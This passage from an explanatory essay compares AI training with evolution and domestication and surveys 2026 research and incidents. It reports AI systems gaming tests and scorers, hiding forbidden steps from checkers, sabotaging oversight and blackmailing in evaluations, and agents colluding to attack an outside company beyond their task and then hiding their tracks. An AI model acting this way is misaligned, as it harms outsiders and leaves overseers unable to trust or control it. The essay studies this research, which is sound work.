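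Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that misbehaviour can also persist while hidden. They trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked them the same questions with and without an instruction to format the answer like Python code, a format that resembled the bad training examples.

| Model | Misaligned answers, usual format | Code format, after 20% insecure code | Code format, after 90% insecure code |
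|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The figures for the usual format apply to every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. Someone who tested only in that format would have thought these models were almost fine. Training a misaligned model on 10,000 good examples afterwards didn't solve the problem either, so the 200 examples that worked for Wang and colleagues may have hidden some of the misbehaviour instead of removing it.

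In another version, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers to a person who was bored on a road trip. When the person was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

This resembles what happened with Ofria's digital organisms, but the causes were different. Ofria's system deleted organisms that failed the test, which left the ones that could pass it. Nobody selected Dubiński's models for passing tests. They learned that bad answers go with certain cues, as you would expect from a network that predicts text from its context. Ordinary machine-learning reasoning explains more here than evolution does, though anyone who knew about Ofria's organisms had a good reason to vary the test.

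### When cheating spreads

Training a model on insecure code is artificial, but reward hacking happens in normal development. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack.

According to The Decoder, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that these tasks came from the development of Claude. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals, hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do so.

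In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built a smaller version that other researchers can use. They gave Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into it. By the end of training, the models that had discovered how to cheat did so almost every time.

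The researchers then measured misconduct in three ways. An automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour in conversation. In a second test, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. In a third, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to give the AI a bigger role. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in training runs where the model never discovered cheating.

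Next, they repeated the training with an added instruction, telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still cheated, but they scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic's original study had found the same effect, and this kind of instruction was the most reliable remedy it tested. The Decoder reports that strict instructions *not* to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely.

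Giving a model permission to cheat can make it better behaved because the same act can mean different things under different rules. A footballer who picks up the ball is breaking the rules, unless they are the goalkeeper. If training rewards a model for cheating against instructions, it reinforces being the sort of system that breaks rules. If the instructions allow the cheating, the same behaviour implies much less about what the model should do elsewhere.

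The cheating itself resembles the behavior of digital organisms and evolved programs, such as the program that deleted the answer files. Those experiments were a good warning that any strong search will exploit a faulty measure, and people who train AI systems had learned the same lesson from their own failures.

The problems, loopholes and rewards were the same with and without the instruction. A theory based only on what gets rewarded would therefore predict similar systems, but the systems came out very different. Wade couldn't have made his beetles less cannibalistic by telling them that eating eggs was allowed. This is probably the clearest case in which reasoning about language models as language models works better than comparing training with evolution.

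Jose and Stastny note, however, that another replication, by Satvik Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such instructions. When Wang and colleagues let a model cheat on real coding tasks, it didn't become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained with this type of instruction can misbehave later when given a similar prompt, even one that resembles the instruction only in form and says the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still there, when the models trained on their own answers, which is closer to how companies train them.

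Ordinary machine-learning reasoning can go wrong here too. Because the instruction had worked, Jose and Stastny tried teaching a model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful and compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably and defended that view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, while models without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. The documents made the problem worse, perhaps by strengthening the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break.

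### Developers who keep fixing the test

If cheating in training can spread, the obvious remedy is to stop rewarding it, but developers may not find every flawed task in advance. The developers of Avalon-M1, a system that trains groups of AI agents together, checked their training tasks before the run but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 sets of tasks during it (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). Some tasks leaked the answer, and one well-known set left the official solution in the project's history, where an agent could look it up. Other tasks couldn't be solved.

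Sims and Krcah dealt with their falling creatures in the same way, on a much smaller scale. The approach fits the domestication argument well, because people watched what their criterion was producing and changed it, whereas in natural selection no one revises the criterion in response to unwanted results.

Efforts to reduce cheating may be working. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower measured rate could mean that models have become more honest or harder to catch, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. But a lower rate would be hard to explain with a theory in which training inevitably makes systems worse.

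### What agents wanted in the 2026 incidents

Researchers design experiments like these to see whether an AI will misbehave when given the opportunity. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and investigators could read much of what the agents had written while deciding what to do.

In the largest case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately got in touch with one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that wasn't part of their assigned task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they were looking for a way to get a passing score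 anyway.

The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They put a lot of work into hiding what they had done, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer. They never found a general way to do so in the week that METR studied, and the check that worried them most wasn't in use.

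This case fits the proxy argument less well than it first appears to. The agents did go after the score rather than the skill the test was supposed to measure. But the usual lesson of human evolution is that minds don't end up wanting what selection measured, and these agents seem to have cared a great deal about the measure itself. In that respect they are closer to a species that, unlike ours, donates to sperm banks at every opportunity.

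One could reply that the score was a proxy. The agents were taking a test, so a pass probably brought them no reward, and pursuing it anyway resembles enjoying sex with contraception. Both readings are possible, which suggests that the comparison with evolution is too flexible to have predicted much here. Ordinary reasoning about reward hacking gives a simpler forecast. If you train systems hard to pass automatic tests, some will try to pass in unintended ways.

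The evidence counts against the survival argument. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and some ended their own runs, to get information for the others. An agent that valued its own continuation above everything would be unlikely to do this. Hamilton's rule implies that selection among exact copies could produce such sacrifice, but only if helpful agents left more copies than unhelpful ones, and nobody has shown that this happened. OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, so training might have rewarded them for cooperating. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

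Anthropic assessed four incidents involving its own models in September 2026. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the real internet. It found that the models were reckless, because they kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm. It also found that their reasoning was biased, because they tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were interacting with were real.

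Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to avoid oversight, which counts against both a hidden plan and a drive to spread. One model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when the researchers reran that part of the incident.

If anything, these incidents fit the domestication argument, including its unpleasant side. Companies wanted agents that persist at hard tasks and got them. The people harmed were outsiders whose interests had little effect on the score, much as Trut's foxes were friendly to their handlers but snarled at one another. If the argument is right, developers should also be able to correct a fault once they measure it. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic couldn't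 find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but found that more training on aligned behaviour reduced it.

The 30% figure is still high, and it comes from a simulation. The evidence about motives is also weaker than it appears, because it comes largely from what the models wrote. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but it later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. METR had the same kind of evidence about OpenAI's agents, and had to use AI to read most of it.

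### Teaching good behaviour

A collection of failures gives a lopsided picture because good behaviour usually goes unreported. The same experiments also contain evidence that training can instil what developers want. The original GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers, though it was trained on an enormous amount of malicious text, and even Betley's misaligned model refused to give a recipe for napalm.

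Emergent misalignment depends on the model having something like a concept of bad behaviour. It had to group insecure code with murder and Nazis, although nobody had labelled the code as bad. Pope had argued that language models differ from our ancestors in this way, since training can build on human concepts the models already have. The experiments support him on this point, but they also support Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that having a concept isn't the same as caring about it, because 6,000 examples made the model misaligned and a few hundred seemed to reverse this.

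In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the most systematic evidence of success. They had Claude Opus 4.8 act as a team of researchers and try to fix ten known failures in small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The AI researchers proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the scores and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

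For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score had closed:

*share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

If a perfect score is 1, a model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when progress is uneven across tests. With two tests, closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30% (√(0.9 × 0.1)).

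| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents or data | 79% |
| Giving in to tricks for getting harmful answers | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

A method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. According to Anthropic's summary, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap for deception, though each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

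This illustrates the domestication argument, because Chen and colleagues picked traits, measured them and kept whatever improved them, as Muir did with his hens. The table also shows that the gains were uneven, with the least improvement on sycophancy, the fault that selection for pleasing users tends to encourage.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a test that the AI researchers had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A pessimist who relied on the proxy argument might have expected the models to learn tricks that worked only on the tests used in training, but they mostly didn't. The results better fit the ordinary machine-learning view that training on varied examples of a behaviour usually carries over to similar ones. That is also the reason for using several different tests, like moving the coin around.

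How far this result generalizes is less certain. The unseen tests covered the same ten failures, which researchers already knew how to measure. The largest models had about 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Soares's argument concerns systems so capable that people can no longer correct them, and nobody can test that on a model this size.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating by AI systems acting as researchers in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those results. This count leaves out any cheating they missed. Some of the systems resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step from the program that checked their work.
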